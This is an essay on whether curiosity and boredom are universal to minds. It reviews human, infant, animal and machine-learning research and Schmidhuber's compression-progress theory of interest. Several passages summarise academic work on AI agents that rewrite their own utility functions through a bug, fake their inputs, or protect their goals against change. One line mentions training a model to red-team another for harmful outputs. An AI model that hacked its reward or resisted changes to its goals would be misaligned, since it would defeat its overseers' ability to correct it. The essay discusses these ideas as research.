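Unlike the value of information in the previous section, this measure does not depend on whether the information is useful or even true. Peterson and Verstynen accept that, under their theory, learning fictions and disinformation has positive value, and they think this fits how people behave.

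Peterson and Verstynen tested the rule against seven other strategies in simulated lever problems. On most of them it did as well as the others or slightly better, although its exploration never aimed at reward. It had a large advantage in one ten-lever problem, where the best lever's rewards shrank at first and recovered only after about 20 pulls. Strategies that explored for the sake of reward did little better than chance there, because the early rewards steered them away from the best lever. The curious agent also did much better than the others when the settings were chosen at random.

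But the rule has to compare information with food as if they were measured in the same units, and Peterson and Verstynen conjecture that the two matter equally for survival. They admit that they replaced a problem nobody can solve with a related one they can. They also haven't shown that the theory describes animal behaviour in detail. It predicts that a reward should not change how an animal explores, but they cite an experiment in which rats explored a maze differently when there was food at the end. Their simulations do show that an agent can explore for the sake of learning and lose little or no reward.

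### What boredom responds to

If boredom is part of such a drive, people should be bored when they have nothing left to learn, even if they are doing well. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, tested this by asking 25 Princeton students to predict numbers between 0 and 100 from a virtual machine. More accurate predictions earned more points. There were three kinds of game, and the students regularly rated how bored they were. Geana (2015), in *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration*, her doctoral dissertation, gives the average ratings:

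| Game | What the player could learn | Average boredom |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers clustered around a fixed average | The average | 41 |
| Every number equally likely | Nothing, because there was no pattern | 63 |
| Next number displayed before the guess | Nothing, because the player already had the answer | 80 |

The students were most bored by the game in which points were easiest to earn. In the random games, they started out about as bored as they were in the learnable games, and grew more bored as they gathered evidence that there was no pattern. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the improvement in students' predictions accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in boredom according to the 2016 paper, but 58 per cent according to the dissertation.

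In a second experiment, Geana and colleagues gave 20 students (or 24, judging by some of the statistics) a button that ended the current game and started another. Each game could last up to 100 predictions, and the session lasted about 50 minutes however many games a student played. The students stayed longest in the learnable games and left the games with displayed answers about as early as the random ones. None of them played as someone who wanted only points would have, by staying in every game that displayed the answers and leaving all the others.

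This is some of the best evidence that people value learning as an end, because the students gave up money for it. Geana estimates that they lost only one or two dollars. But she adds that in a pilot study, people left a monotonous task earlier than was in their financial interest even when they could earn as much as $40, roughly three times the usual pay.

The third experiment tested whether boredom depends on what else people could be doing. Forty students played the same two-lever game for 20 minutes, knowing what task would follow. Those expecting an entertaining video found the game more boring than those expecting to count the words in an article about mathematical typography. More bored students also chose the less familiar lever more often in rounds with six free choices, where they could use what they learned, but not in rounds with only one. This correlation doesn't prove that boredom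 made them explore.

The next task had no bearing on which lever was better or how much the students could gain by trying one. So boredom looks more like a general sense of how a situation compares with the alternatives than a careful calculation of what information is worth in the task at hand. People seem to carry that sense over to choices where it doesn't apply.

Even so, people can adjust their search for novelty to suit the task. In another of Geana's experiments, 20 people controlled an archer who faced seven waves of enemies and then had a single shot at their overlord. The game drew each wave's average position from a distribution centred on the overlord. Players could stay with a wave to hit more of its enemies, for a point each, or move on to learn more about where to aim the last shot, which was worth 30 points. They left the early waves, when they still had most to learn about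 the overlord, sooner than the later ones. A forager faces a similar decision about when to leave a patch of food, and *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* adapts the standard ecological model of that decision to the search for information.

These experiments support part of the commenter Tim's argument that human boredom is at least partly instrumental because it varies with the task. But if boredom were wholly instrumental, people would not have left the games that displayed the answers. *Even after learning the right idea, humans and animals still seem to test other approaches* (Orenstein, 2025) describes MIT research in which people and animals that had mastered a task kept trying alternatives to their successful strategy, even though this sometimes led to needless errors. This habit could be useful where the rules might change.

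### Infants and monkeys

The taste for learning appears in infancy. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed sequences of events to seven- and eight-month-olds. They used a statistical model of an ideal learner to score each event by its negative log probability, which is higher for less likely events. The infants were most likely to look away when an event's score was very low or very high. Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants avoid wasting effort on what they already know or can't yet make sense of.

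How much complexity people prefer also depends on what they have already learned. A possible explanation, described in *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience*, is that learners favour sources slightly more informative than what they have mastered. If so, an infant and an adult could follow the same rule and still look at different things.

Wu, Blanchard and colleagues found that rhesus monkeys also paid more attention to moderately surprising events than to very surprising or very predictable ones (*Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, 2022). The monkeys had no task to perform and got no reward for looking.

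In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) tested whether Japanese macaques would seek out moderately uncertain events rather than just look at them. The monkeys played a touchscreen game resembling hide-and-seek, in which each of two buttons made a puppet appear and gave no other reward. The buttons differed in how much noise there was in the puppet's location. One experiment compared an intermediate amount of noise with a low amount, and another compared it with a high amount. When the monkeys could perceive the difference, their choices shifted towards the button with intermediate noise.

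But neither animals nor people always seek uncertainty. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* points to many cases in which people avoid it. In a talk abstract on the site World Wide, researchers report fitting a model of curiosity to a rat's choices between two options. They concluded that the rat had negative curiosity, meaning it preferred the option it was more certain about. Its curiosity rose when it could expect to learn more from an uncertain environment. So the strength of an animal's curiosity, and perhaps whether it seeks or avoids uncertainty, may depend on circumstances.

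### One origin or several?

Humans and macaques shared an ancestor roughly 25 to 30 million years ago. Wu and colleagues suggest that both species inherited their preference for moderate surprise from that ancestor, which would mean the preference evolved only once. To show that curiosity tends to arise wherever there is intelligence, we would need cases where it evolved independently.

Birds and octopuses are better candidates. Young ravens will peck at and carry off almost any new object, although adults tend to be wary of unfamiliar things. This makes sense because a young bird has longer to use what it learns, which is also why an agent should try a new lever early. But birds and mammals share ancestors that lived more than 300 million years ago and already had brains, so both might have inherited some of the mechanisms behind curiosity.

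Octopuses evolved their large brains independently of humans. Our last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. In the 1990s, Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson gave captive octopuses floating pill bottles, and some of the animals repeatedly blew jets of water at the bottle and waited for it to drift back. They could not eat the bottle, so they seem to have been playing. But they kept repeating the same action with the same object, so their play is not especially clear evidence that they love novelty.

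Even octopuses may not have evolved their tendency to explore wholly independently of humans. Peterson and Verstynen cite the neuroscientist Paul Cisek, who traced the evolution of brain circuits from the earliest animals onwards. According to Cisek, the circuits for exploration and for exploiting rewards evolved separately. In early animals, the exploration circuits were closely tied to the main sense organs and got no input from the circuits that regulate the body's needs. If the common ancestor of humans and octopuses already had such a circuit, both inherited a tendency to explore regardless of hunger.

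A worm that moves around when it isn't feeding is doing something much simpler than an octopus playing with a bottle. Perhaps the most likely history is that animals inherited a simple tendency to explore, and several lineages separately developed it into something richer. This would be modest evidence that intelligent animals tend to become curious, but much weaker evidence about minds that did not evolve from animals.

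### Machines that seek novelty

Artificial agents don't inherit anything from early animals, so they can provide a different kind of evidence. But engineers who build curiosity into a machine often got the idea from humans or animals. Their machines can show that curiosity is useful, but not that it would arise if nobody built it in.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated the usefulness of novelty-seeking in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze where the routes that seem to lead towards the exit are dead ends. When they selected the robots that finished closest to the exit, the population usually got stuck. When they ignored the exit and selected robots that finished somewhere new, they nearly always found a robot that could get out. A robot has to move away from the exit for a while to reach it, and selecting for closeness eliminates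 the robots that do this.

Lehman and Stanley also found that selecting for novelty lost most of its advantage when they opened the outer wall of the maze, because robots could then wander off into empty space and finish in endless new places that were nowhere near the exit. The preference for novelty belonged to the procedure that selected the robots, not to the robots themselves, so a search can benefit from such a preference even if nothing it produces has one.

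In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded agents for encountering outcomes they had failed to predict. In the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with no other reward learned to get through part of the first level. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues tested the same kind of reward in 54 environments, many of them video games. Agents often scored well with curiosity as their only reward.

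Games suit curious agents, however. Their designers want to keep people entertained, so they tend to put new scenery and new challenges where a successful player will find them. Losing sends the player back to a familiar starting point, so a curious agent learns to avoid losing. The agents succeed partly because humans built the games for curious players.

Boredom can be useful to a machine too. In *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019) argue that an agent that only seeks the most informative outcomes will become fixated on a few of them, because it has no way to discount what it has already seen. They compare their own algorithm to a game between a thrower and a catcher. The catcher learns to predict the throws, and the thrower gets a reward whenever the catcher improves. Once the catcher can predict a kind of throw, that throw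 earns no more reward, so the thrower has to invent another. In their tests, agents with this form of boredom consistently built better models of their environment than other curious agents did.

More recent work shows more clearly that the choice of curiosity reward matters. Sensorimotor AI's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), based on a talk by Reece Keller, describes a simulated swimmer that was rewarded for prediction errors, using Pathak's method. The swimmer stayed in one place and twitched its joints. It never went near a ball it could have played with, because the twitching alone produced as much prediction error as it could learn from. Unpredictable noise can trap such agents in a similar way.

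*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares three intrinsic rewards in simple grid worlds where task rewards are rare: one for varied experiences, one for reducing uncertainty, and one for gaining control over what happens next. Agents with different rewards explored differently. A human scientist may want all three, but an artificial agent can have any one without the others. So if other minds have a drive to explore, it may differ from ours.

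Researchers now also use curiosity rewards to train language models. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues trained one model to find prompts that made another produce harmful text. Without a bonus for novelty, such a model tends to find a few prompts that work and repeat them, so they rewarded it for prompts unlike those it had already tried. In *CDE* (2025), Runpeng Dai and colleagues gave models learning to solve mathematics problems a bonus for answers to which the models themselves assigned low probability, and reported better results. In both cases, the researchers added the bonus to a reward for the task because a model that repeats its first success stops improving.

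### Exploring without a taste for novelty

A novelty reward is one way to get a limited agent to explore. Another is to have it act at random now and then. Random action can work well when there are only a few possible actions, as Sensorimotor AI notes of simple grid worlds, but it works badly when the agent has to do many things right before it gets any reward. If the agent must make ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random choices will succeed about once in a million attempts. Curiosity has its clearest advantage in such tasks, because a bonus for reaching new places can guide the agent through the intermediate steps.

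A third method is to make the agent optimistic about what it hasn't tried. This may have happened in the experiment with food and water. The animals began by valuing every action at close to zero, and the best reward functions gave slightly negative rewards for ordinary steps taken while hungry. An action that an animal had tried would soon look worse than one it hadn't, so it would keep trying new ones, even though nothing in its reward referred to novelty. Singh and colleagues think the simplest reward functions, which could not give negative rewards, did very badly because they didn't produce this extra exploration.

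The usefulness of a curiosity drive also depends on how limited the agent is. Singh and colleagues define the best reward relative to a particular agent, A. If A knew the range of environments it might face and could plan perfectly, no reward could do better than fitness itself, because A would already explore exactly as much as its fitness required. Any extra reward for novelty would either change nothing or make A explore too much. The worse A is at planning, the more it might gain from a drive that partly substitutes for planning.

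Every animal we know of falls far short of perfect planning, and so do today's artificial agents. Any mind that began as a simple learner, whether through evolution or training, probably had to explore at some stage without being able to plan perfectly. We should therefore expect many minds to have something like a curiosity drive. But we can't conclude that every capable mind must have one, since some could have explored by assuming that untried options were good, by acting at random, or by calculating how useful new information would be.

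## Whether a reasoning mind would adopt, keep or discard the drive

Evolution or training may give many minds a curiosity drive, but a mind that can change its own motives could drop the ones it started with or add new ones. It would have to make those choices using the goals it already has.

### A mind that could add the drive

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a smart AI with no sense of curiosity would give itself one. They first present the case that it would. Knowledge often turns out to be useful in ways nobody foresaw, and a mind with no interest in learning would miss it. It might even die because of a fact it had never bothered to learn. So the AI would choose to delight in discovery if the only alternative were never to investigate anything.

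Yudkowsky and Soares call this a false dilemma, because a mind can also investigate whatever it estimates is worth knowing. The forum post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* makes the same point about survival. An AI could avoid walking in front of trucks without fearing death, because it can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it.

One objection is that some discoveries seem to need curiosity, as when someone digs up an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people have instincts about which oddities are worth a look. A strange squawking in the bathroom makes them very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, and a hand still attached to its wrist doesn't make them curious at all. A mind without these instincts could study past cases of lucky discovery and work out how often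 each kind of oddity leads to something useful. Suppose one odd patch in a thousand hides something worth 5,000 units, and digging uses 1 unit. Digging then gains 4 units on average, so the mind should dig even though it has no idea what it might find. If digging used 10 units, it would lose 5 on average, and the mind should leave the patch alone.

A mind that already does this has little to gain from enjoying it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding the drive to taking a pill that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. If you were driving to buy groceries, the delight wouldn't help you buy them, and it might get in the way if you stayed in the car park opening and closing the door. Similarly, a chess player who grew fond of pawns would probably play worse than one who protected a pawn only when that helped to win.

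Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the pleasure of curiosity is not in itself a reason for an AI to adopt the drive. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. But it refuses, because it judges the change by the number of cubes, and its future self would spend resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes. They point out that you would likewise refuse a pill that made you care only about titanium cubes, even though you would beg to stay that way after taking it.

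An AI that did care about feeling good still wouldn't have to become curious. It could make itself feel good all the time, whether or not it discovered anything.

A mind that worried about exploring too little could also adopt a rule, such as trying something unfamiliar one time in twenty, which would be safer than acquiring a new terminal value. It could drop the rule if exploring stopped being useful, but a terminal value would be much harder to drop, because the mind would use that value to judge any proposal to remove it.

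Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that an AI will repair whatever it currently counts as a flaw. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they give the example of an AI that keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments. Nearly every AI would want to correct this, because bad predictions get in the way of almost any goal. An AI would not count failing to enjoy the experiments as a flaw in the same way.

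### What the calculation costs

But even a rough estimate of what information is worth takes effort. If a crude curiosity drive wastes a tenth of an agent's effort, and careful estimates would take a fifth, the agent should rely on the drive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to spot useful patterns far faster than natural selection did, which would let it make good estimates with less effort than weaker minds need.

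A commenter on the forum post accepted that a superintelligence could arrive at curious behaviour through planning, but asked how a mind would become that capable without a curiosity drive. The commenter expected powerful AIs to have such drives by default, because they let a system improve through free play. But a mind that needed the drive at first has less reason to keep it once it can plan well.

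Even a weak mind may have alternatives to both the drive and the calculation. Another commenter argued that a kitten has to play because nobody can copy a trained cat's skills into its brain, whereas a robot cat could start with skills copied from other robots. The commenter also described robots that each commit to one theory of the world and act on it until they succeed or are destroyed. If they pool their results, the population explores thoroughly even though each robot is closed-minded.

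The estimates also depend on the mind's beliefs, which may be wrong. If the mind thinks that only one odd patch in a million hides treasure, it will never dig, so it will never find out that the true figure is one in a thousand. Studying past discoveries won't help much with a kind of surprise that has never happened before. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) notes that even an agent that reasons perfectly from its starting beliefs may explore too little and get stuck with false beliefs about the world.

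An engineer can correct for this by making the agent sometimes explore at random. But Everitt and colleagues add that random exploration typically lowers the score the agent expects, so an agent that can rewrite itself may remove the correction. Similarly, a mind might delete a curiosity drive that would help it in the long run, because it doesn't know what it would miss. So the existence of unforeseeable discoveries is a better argument that curiosity is useful than that a reasoning mind would choose it.

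Human curiosity is also an imperfect guide to useful knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people long accepted Thor's anger as a great explanation for thunderstorms, and that the far more useful mathematics of lightning often bores students. Our curiosity evolved long before science, and evolution has not had time to make us enthusiastic about the most useful kinds of learning.

### A mind that could remove the drive

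Yudkowsky and Soares think a mind that is not attached to its curiosity may remove that drive once it can reason explicitly about what to investigate.

Keeping the drive can reduce an agent's total reward. Suppose an agent has 1,000 pulls left and already knows that one lever always yields 1 unit and the other always yields 0, so it has nothing left to learn. If its drive makes it use 100 pulls on the second lever for the sake of variety, it collects 900 units instead of 1,000. An agent that cares only about reward should therefore remove the drive if doing so sacrifices fewer than 100 units.

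But suppose the agent also values variety as an end, and that 100 varied pulls are worth 200 units to it.

| | Payoff | Value of variety to the present agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the drive | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Remove the drive | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

This agent should keep the drive. If it removed the drive, its future self would be content without variety, but the agent has to choose by its current values. The titanium-cube maximiser refuses to start valuing happiness for the same reason.

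Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this result, building on Omohundro's claim that almost all advanced systems will protect their goals. They imagine an agent that can rewrite its own utility function, the rule by which it scores what happens, at any step. They show that it will make only harmless changes if it

- predicts how the change would affect its later behaviour
- judges the results by its present utility function.

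The proof does not depend on what the agent wants, as long as its beliefs and scores ignore the act of rewriting itself. One of the utility functions they mention is for a knowledge-seeking agent, which gives each history of actions and observations the score

> 1 − (the probability the agent's beliefs assign to that history).

A history the agent considered 90 per cent likely scores 0.1, and one it considered 1 per cent likely scores 0.99. If an agent with this utility function met both conditions, it would have as much reason to keep seeking the unexpected as the cube maximiser has to keep making cubes.

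Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept this. In a footnote on the If Anyone Builds It website, they say AIs face pressure to pursue information more efficiently "if they don't otherwise prefer doing it in an emotional way". So their prediction that many minds would replace the drive depends on how many come to value it for its own sake. The argument about preserving goals can't settle that, because it applies equally to minds that love novelty and minds that are indifferent to it.

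Some agents would not protect their goals. Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it judges each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment. The best plan for such an agent is to rewrite its utility function so that everything gets the highest possible score. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it do this and then no longer needs to win. A hedonistic knowledge-seeker could do the same, and would then have no reason to look at anything new.

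An agent might also keep its goals but fake its inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent that could do this: those seeking reward, a goal, correct predictions or knowledge. Being able to fake inputs undermined the first three, but the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as expected, presumably because it would learn nothing from inputs it had made up. A mind that could fake its inputs may therefore keep exploring if it wants knowledge, but would fake them if it wanted only the satisfaction of knowing.

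Hardship can also make an agent give up something it values for its own sake. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products. A defeated military system would give up some of its original goals rather than be destroyed. A mind that values novelty might likewise agree to want less of it if it would otherwise get none.

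### Thinking for pleasure

If a mind enjoys thinking, it has a reason to keep thinking after it has solved its problems. Venkatesh Rao argues in *Intelligence Reconsidered* (2017) that writers on AI have neglected this. He borrows a distinction from Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* between thought, which is mental activity for its own sake, and cognition, which is reasoning towards an end. He defines intelligence as the ability to think interesting thoughts, meaning thoughts that are enjoyable to think.

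Rao argues that even a brilliant mind will try to finish thinking with as little effort as possible if it thinks only because it has to. A mediocre mind that enjoys thinking will continue until it is tired or bored, so it will probably think more overall. He suggests that this enjoyment evolved because exploring was useful, but then led people to think about things unrelated to survival. If so, minds that think for pleasure may make useful discoveries that an efficient mind would never have looked for.

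This is a plausible account of why humans keep thinking when they don't need to, but it gives little reason to expect the same of other minds. Rao's definition makes curiosity part of intelligence, but a mind could fail to meet the definition and still be better than any human at science or engineering. He accepts that a mind that thinks only to achieve its goals might solve its problems permanently and then stop thinking. He also says it would be interesting to try to develop an AI that thinks because it likes to, which suggests he doesn't expect one to arise automatically.

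### One motive among many

Yudkowsky and Soares expect real AIs, unlike the cube maximiser, to have many goals that may conflict. Humans also have such goals, and they don't neatly separate means from ends. For example, someone who has driven the same route to the grocery store a hundred times may miss the drive after moving to another city, although at first it was only a way to get groceries.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that large language models might end up with instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values "just like humans did". They add that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information, though these probably wouldn't look exactly like human curiosity. An AI that started exploring because it was useful could therefore come to value exploring for its own sake, and would then have reason to protect that drive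 even after it stopped being useful.

Whether this happens may depend on small accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their personal philosophy to a particular thought they had one day when they were about six. These people tend to say they might easily never have had the thought. Yudkowsky and Soares think equally small twists in a self-modifying AI's early thoughts could decide which of its preferences win out. If they are right, two AIs with very similar training could end up with different attitudes to novelty.

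A mind might also keep the drive and hardly ever act on it. Take the agent with two levers that valued 100 varied pulls at 200 units, and suppose that each further varied pull matters less to it than the last, so that n of them are worth 20√n. With 1,000 pulls left, its total is

> (1,000 − n) + 20√n,

which is highest when n is 100. But if it had a million pulls left, the best n would still be 100. Variety would take up one pull in ten thousand instead of one in ten.

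The result is different if the agent thinks of variety as something that makes the rest of its life worth more. Suppose it multiplies the two values together, and scores its life as

> (payoff)^0.9 × (number of varied pulls)^0.1.

It would then spend a tenth of its pulls on variety, however long it lived. Both agents value novelty as an end and would refuse to have the drive removed, but over a long enough life the first would behave almost exactly like an agent that had never had the drive.

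## Whether one measure of interest could fit every mind

A mind that wants novelty for its own sake needs a way to tell what is novel. People often can't say how they do this, but an engineer who builds a curious machine has to write down a rule. If one such rule suited every mind, minds with nothing else in common could share a criterion of interest.

The computer scientists Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, compare five rules, which reward rarity, prediction error, information gain, learning progress and compression progress. They treat interest as a relation between an object and the observer's current state. A universal measure would therefore have to be a formula that takes the observer as one of its inputs, not a list of interesting things.

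### Rarity and surprise

The simplest rule rewards an agent for encountering things it has rarely encountered before. This works in a small world, such as a house with twelve rooms, where a robot will visit every room. But once the robot has seen each room equally often, it will keep visiting them without learning anything more.

In a larger world, the rule's results depend on what the agent counts as the same thing. No two pebbles on a beach are exactly alike, so a robot that treats each pebble as a separate thing will find every one new, while a robot that treats all pebbles as one thing will soon find nothing new in them. The rule doesn't specify how to group pebbles. Yudkowsky's imaginary aliens, who find a video game new after a slight change in the colour of its pixels, could be following the same rule as a human who groups things more coarsely.

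Another rule rewards prediction error, giving an agent more reward for observations it thought less probable. A common measure of surprise is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the agent gave to the observation. Suppose a television shows static made of 1,000 pixels, each equally likely to be black or white. Every frame gives the agent 1,000 bits of surprise, however many it has already watched. A documentary becomes less surprising as the agent learns from it, so the agent will eventually prefer the static.

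This is the noisy TV problem. It arises because the rule treats all uncertainty alike, whether or not learning can reduce it. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recalls that his first curious systems, in 1990, had this fault, and that by 1991 he was rewarding improvements in prediction instead of prediction errors. He adds that an agent can also get stuck on a pattern that is too hard for it to learn. The simulated swimmer that twitched its joints and ignored the ball had a similar problem.

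Rewarding an agent for accurate predictions would be no better, because it could then earn reward by sitting in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Schmidhuber argues that the dark room and the static are equally boring, since the agent has nothing left to learn from either.

### Information gain and learning progress

The next rule rewards an observation for changing what the agent believes. If the agent has a probability for each of several hypotheses, then

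> information gain = sum over hypotheses h of P(h | observation) × log₂ [P(h | observation) / P(h)].

P(h) is the probability of h before the observation, and P(h | observation) is its probability afterwards. Mathematicians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If it lands heads, the probability that it has two heads rises from a half to two thirds, and the agent gains about 0.08 bits. If it lands tails, the agent knows that the coin is fair and gains 1 bit. Later tosses still surprise the agent, but it learns nothing more about the coin from them, so the gain is zero. The agent would stop watching static for the same reason.

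But an agent that had been 99 per cent sure the coin was fair would have gained less than 0.02 bits from the same tail. Because their priors differ, one agent learns far more than the other from the same toss, even though both use the same formula.

Information gain also depends on which hypotheses the agent has. If they include how each toss will land, as well as what kind of coin it is, the agent gains one bit of information from every toss of a fair coin, and the static becomes interesting again. An agent with too few hypotheses may miss a pattern that is there. Schmidhuber gives the example of π. A short program can compute all its digits, but an agent whose hypotheses cover only statistical patterns among recent digits could read them forever and still do no better than guessing.

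Some evidence suggests that people respond to information gain. Schmidhuber reports that in 2005 Baldi and Itti used this measure, which they called Bayesian surprise, to explain some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches had. But this evidence comes only from humans, whose shared history may explain the result, so it doesn't show that other minds would respond the same way.

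A fourth rule rewards learning progress, meaning any improvement in the agent's score on some task. Watching static earns no reward because it never improves the score. But what the agent finds interesting depends on the task. An agent that scores itself by its chess results would find a book about whales completely dull. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that many tasks aren't rich enough for an agent to keep learning indefinitely.

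Many modern AI systems, including language models, learn to give high probability to the data they observe. An agent could do this perfectly on past data by memorising it, even though the task is much broader than chess and might seem to suit any mind. Measured by learning progress, memorising would be a great success, because the measure doesn't include the size of the agent's model.

### Compression progress

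The fifth rule corrects this by counting the model as part of the description:

> total description length = bits needed to describe the model + bits needed to describe the data with the model's help
>
> compression progress = total description length before − total description length after.

An agent that memorises 1,000 bits of data makes no progress, because its model grows by as many bits as its description of the data shrinks. It makes progress only when it finds a regularity that saves more bits than it takes to state.

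Suppose a 60-bit rule generates a string of 1,000 bits. Several observers look at the string, and then at 1,000 coin tosses.

| Observer and data | Bits before | Bits after | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovers the rule | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |
| Already knows the rule | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Cannot compute the rule | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Anyone, looking at the coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

All the observers have the same criterion, but only one finds the string interesting, and only until it has absorbed the rule. The observer who already knows the rule and the one who can't compute it are both bored, for opposite reasons. They agree with everyone else about the coin tosses. (A run of tosses could happen to contain a pattern, but fewer than one 1,000-bit string in 2⁹³⁹ has a description of 60 bits or less, because there aren't enough short descriptions to go round.)

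Compression progress, unlike information gain from a new observation, can come from rethinking old data. Johannes Kepler used observations that Tycho Brahe had already made to work out that Mars moves in an ellipse. The ellipse let him describe the same records more briefly.

Schmidhuber distinguishes what is interesting from what is beautiful. He proposes that an observation is more beautiful to an observer the fewer bits it takes the observer to describe, compared with other observations of the same kind. Interest is the rate at which that beauty increases:

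> I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t.

Here B is the beauty of data D to an observer in state O at time t, and I is how interesting the data is to that observer. A face close to the average of those you have seen needs few extra bits to encode, so on this theory it is beautiful, but it may quickly stop being interesting.

Schmidhuber applies his formula only to observers that are improving but computationally limited, which presumably includes every physical mind. A mind that instantly found the shortest description of everything it saw could never improve its descriptions, so nothing would be interesting to it in this sense.

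### Science, art and jokes

In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) postulates that "human or other intelligent agents" work, or should work, on principles of this kind. His 2008 paper applies a single principle to science, art, music and humour.

Science is the easiest case. Newton's law of gravity can be written in a few symbols, but it greatly shortens the description of falling apples and many other objects. Einstein's theory then shortened the description of the cases that deviated from Newton's predictions.

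Schmidhuber thinks artists do something similar when they combine familiar things in a way that reveals an unnoticed regularity, so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts would separately. A scientist states the regularity, but someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without being able to say what they have learned. He explains jokes the same way. He also recalls that when he learned to juggle as an adult, he saw an idiotic grin in the mirror each time he improved, and that his small daughter grinned the same way when she first stood up.

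On this theory, a listener should avoid both a song they have just heard ten times and one so strange that they can't find any pattern in it. Schmidhuber uses this to explain why Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop. Its structure is harder for most people to hear, but those who have studied its principles tend to like it more. He rejects earlier theories that looked for an ideal ratio of the expected to the unexpected in a work, because the right ratio depends on what the listener knows and how they learn.

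A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), who heard Schmidhuber present the theory that year, objected that reducing things to their essence is only one part of intelligence, and that most creativity and humour do the opposite. The blogger's example was *Autumn Rhythm*, one of Jackson Pollock's drip paintings. Even if fractals explain some of its appeal, the blogger argued, people are in awe of the painting and not of the simple equations behind fractals.

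Schmidhuber could reply that the viewer doesn't need to enjoy the equations themselves. If the viewer's eye gradually picks up a regularity in the paint, that counts as progress under the theory, even if the viewer has never heard of a fractal. But this reply makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can suggest an unconscious discovery whenever someone enjoys a work of art. Schmidhuber also says the theory isn't about some pleasures, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that someone loves because it reminds them of a first kiss. People who call such a song beautiful are using a wider notion of beauty than his.

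He does propose a better test, which is whether people enjoy a task most when their predictions are improving fastest. Experiments in which students were least bored by games with something to learn offer some evidence that they do. But these experiments can't show that people care about compression in particular, because a student working out a machine's average was gaining information, predicting better and compressing the numbers all at once.

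Schmidhuber extends the theory to other minds by arguing that regularities in the past usually help to predict the future, so every intelligent system with future goals should want to compress its history. This gives such a system a reason to look for regularities that might help it, but not to value all regularities equally.

A formula can also describe a mind that isn't motivated by what the formula measures. We could calculate a paperclip maximiser's compression progress at every moment, just as we could calculate its temperature, even if it wasn't trying to increase either.

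### Interest as a forecast

An agent can calculate its reward from information gain, learning progress or compression progress only after it has done the learning, which is a practical weakness of all three measures. A person choosing a book wants to know beforehand whether it will be interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interest as expected future compression progress. They think this is close to what people mean when they call something interesting because there seems to be more to discover in it.

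The change helps explain why the students in Geana's experiment grew bored with the random games only gradually, even though there was never anything to learn from them. The gradual onset makes sense if boredom depends on how much people expect to learn.

An agent could try to learn from experience which things will teach it something, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber list several obstacles. Things become less interesting as the agent learns about them, so what it should study keeps changing. The agent may need a whole course of training to find out how much a task would have taught it. And when it has studied many things at once, it can't easily tell which of them made it better.

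Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask instead whether the history of discoveries about an object can predict more discoveries. An agent might search for descriptions of a string, starting with simple models and moving to more complex ones. The length of its best description stays the same until a more complex model captures a new regularity, then drops suddenly. If the last discovery used a model of 40 bits, and the agent has since tried everything up to 50 bits without success, they call the gap of 10 bits the stagnation length.

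Whether the agent should continue depends on what kinds of string it expects to encounter, so they consider three priors and explain them using the image of a monkey at a keyboard.

| Prior | How the string arises | Chance of more progress after a gap of g bits | Bits saved if it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The monkey types the string | Roughly 2⁻ᵍ | About 2 |
| Algorithmic | The monkey types a program that outputs the string | Roughly 2⁻ᵍ, but larger than under the length prior | About half of what remains |
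| Speed | As above, but slow programs count for less | Near zero | About half of what remains |

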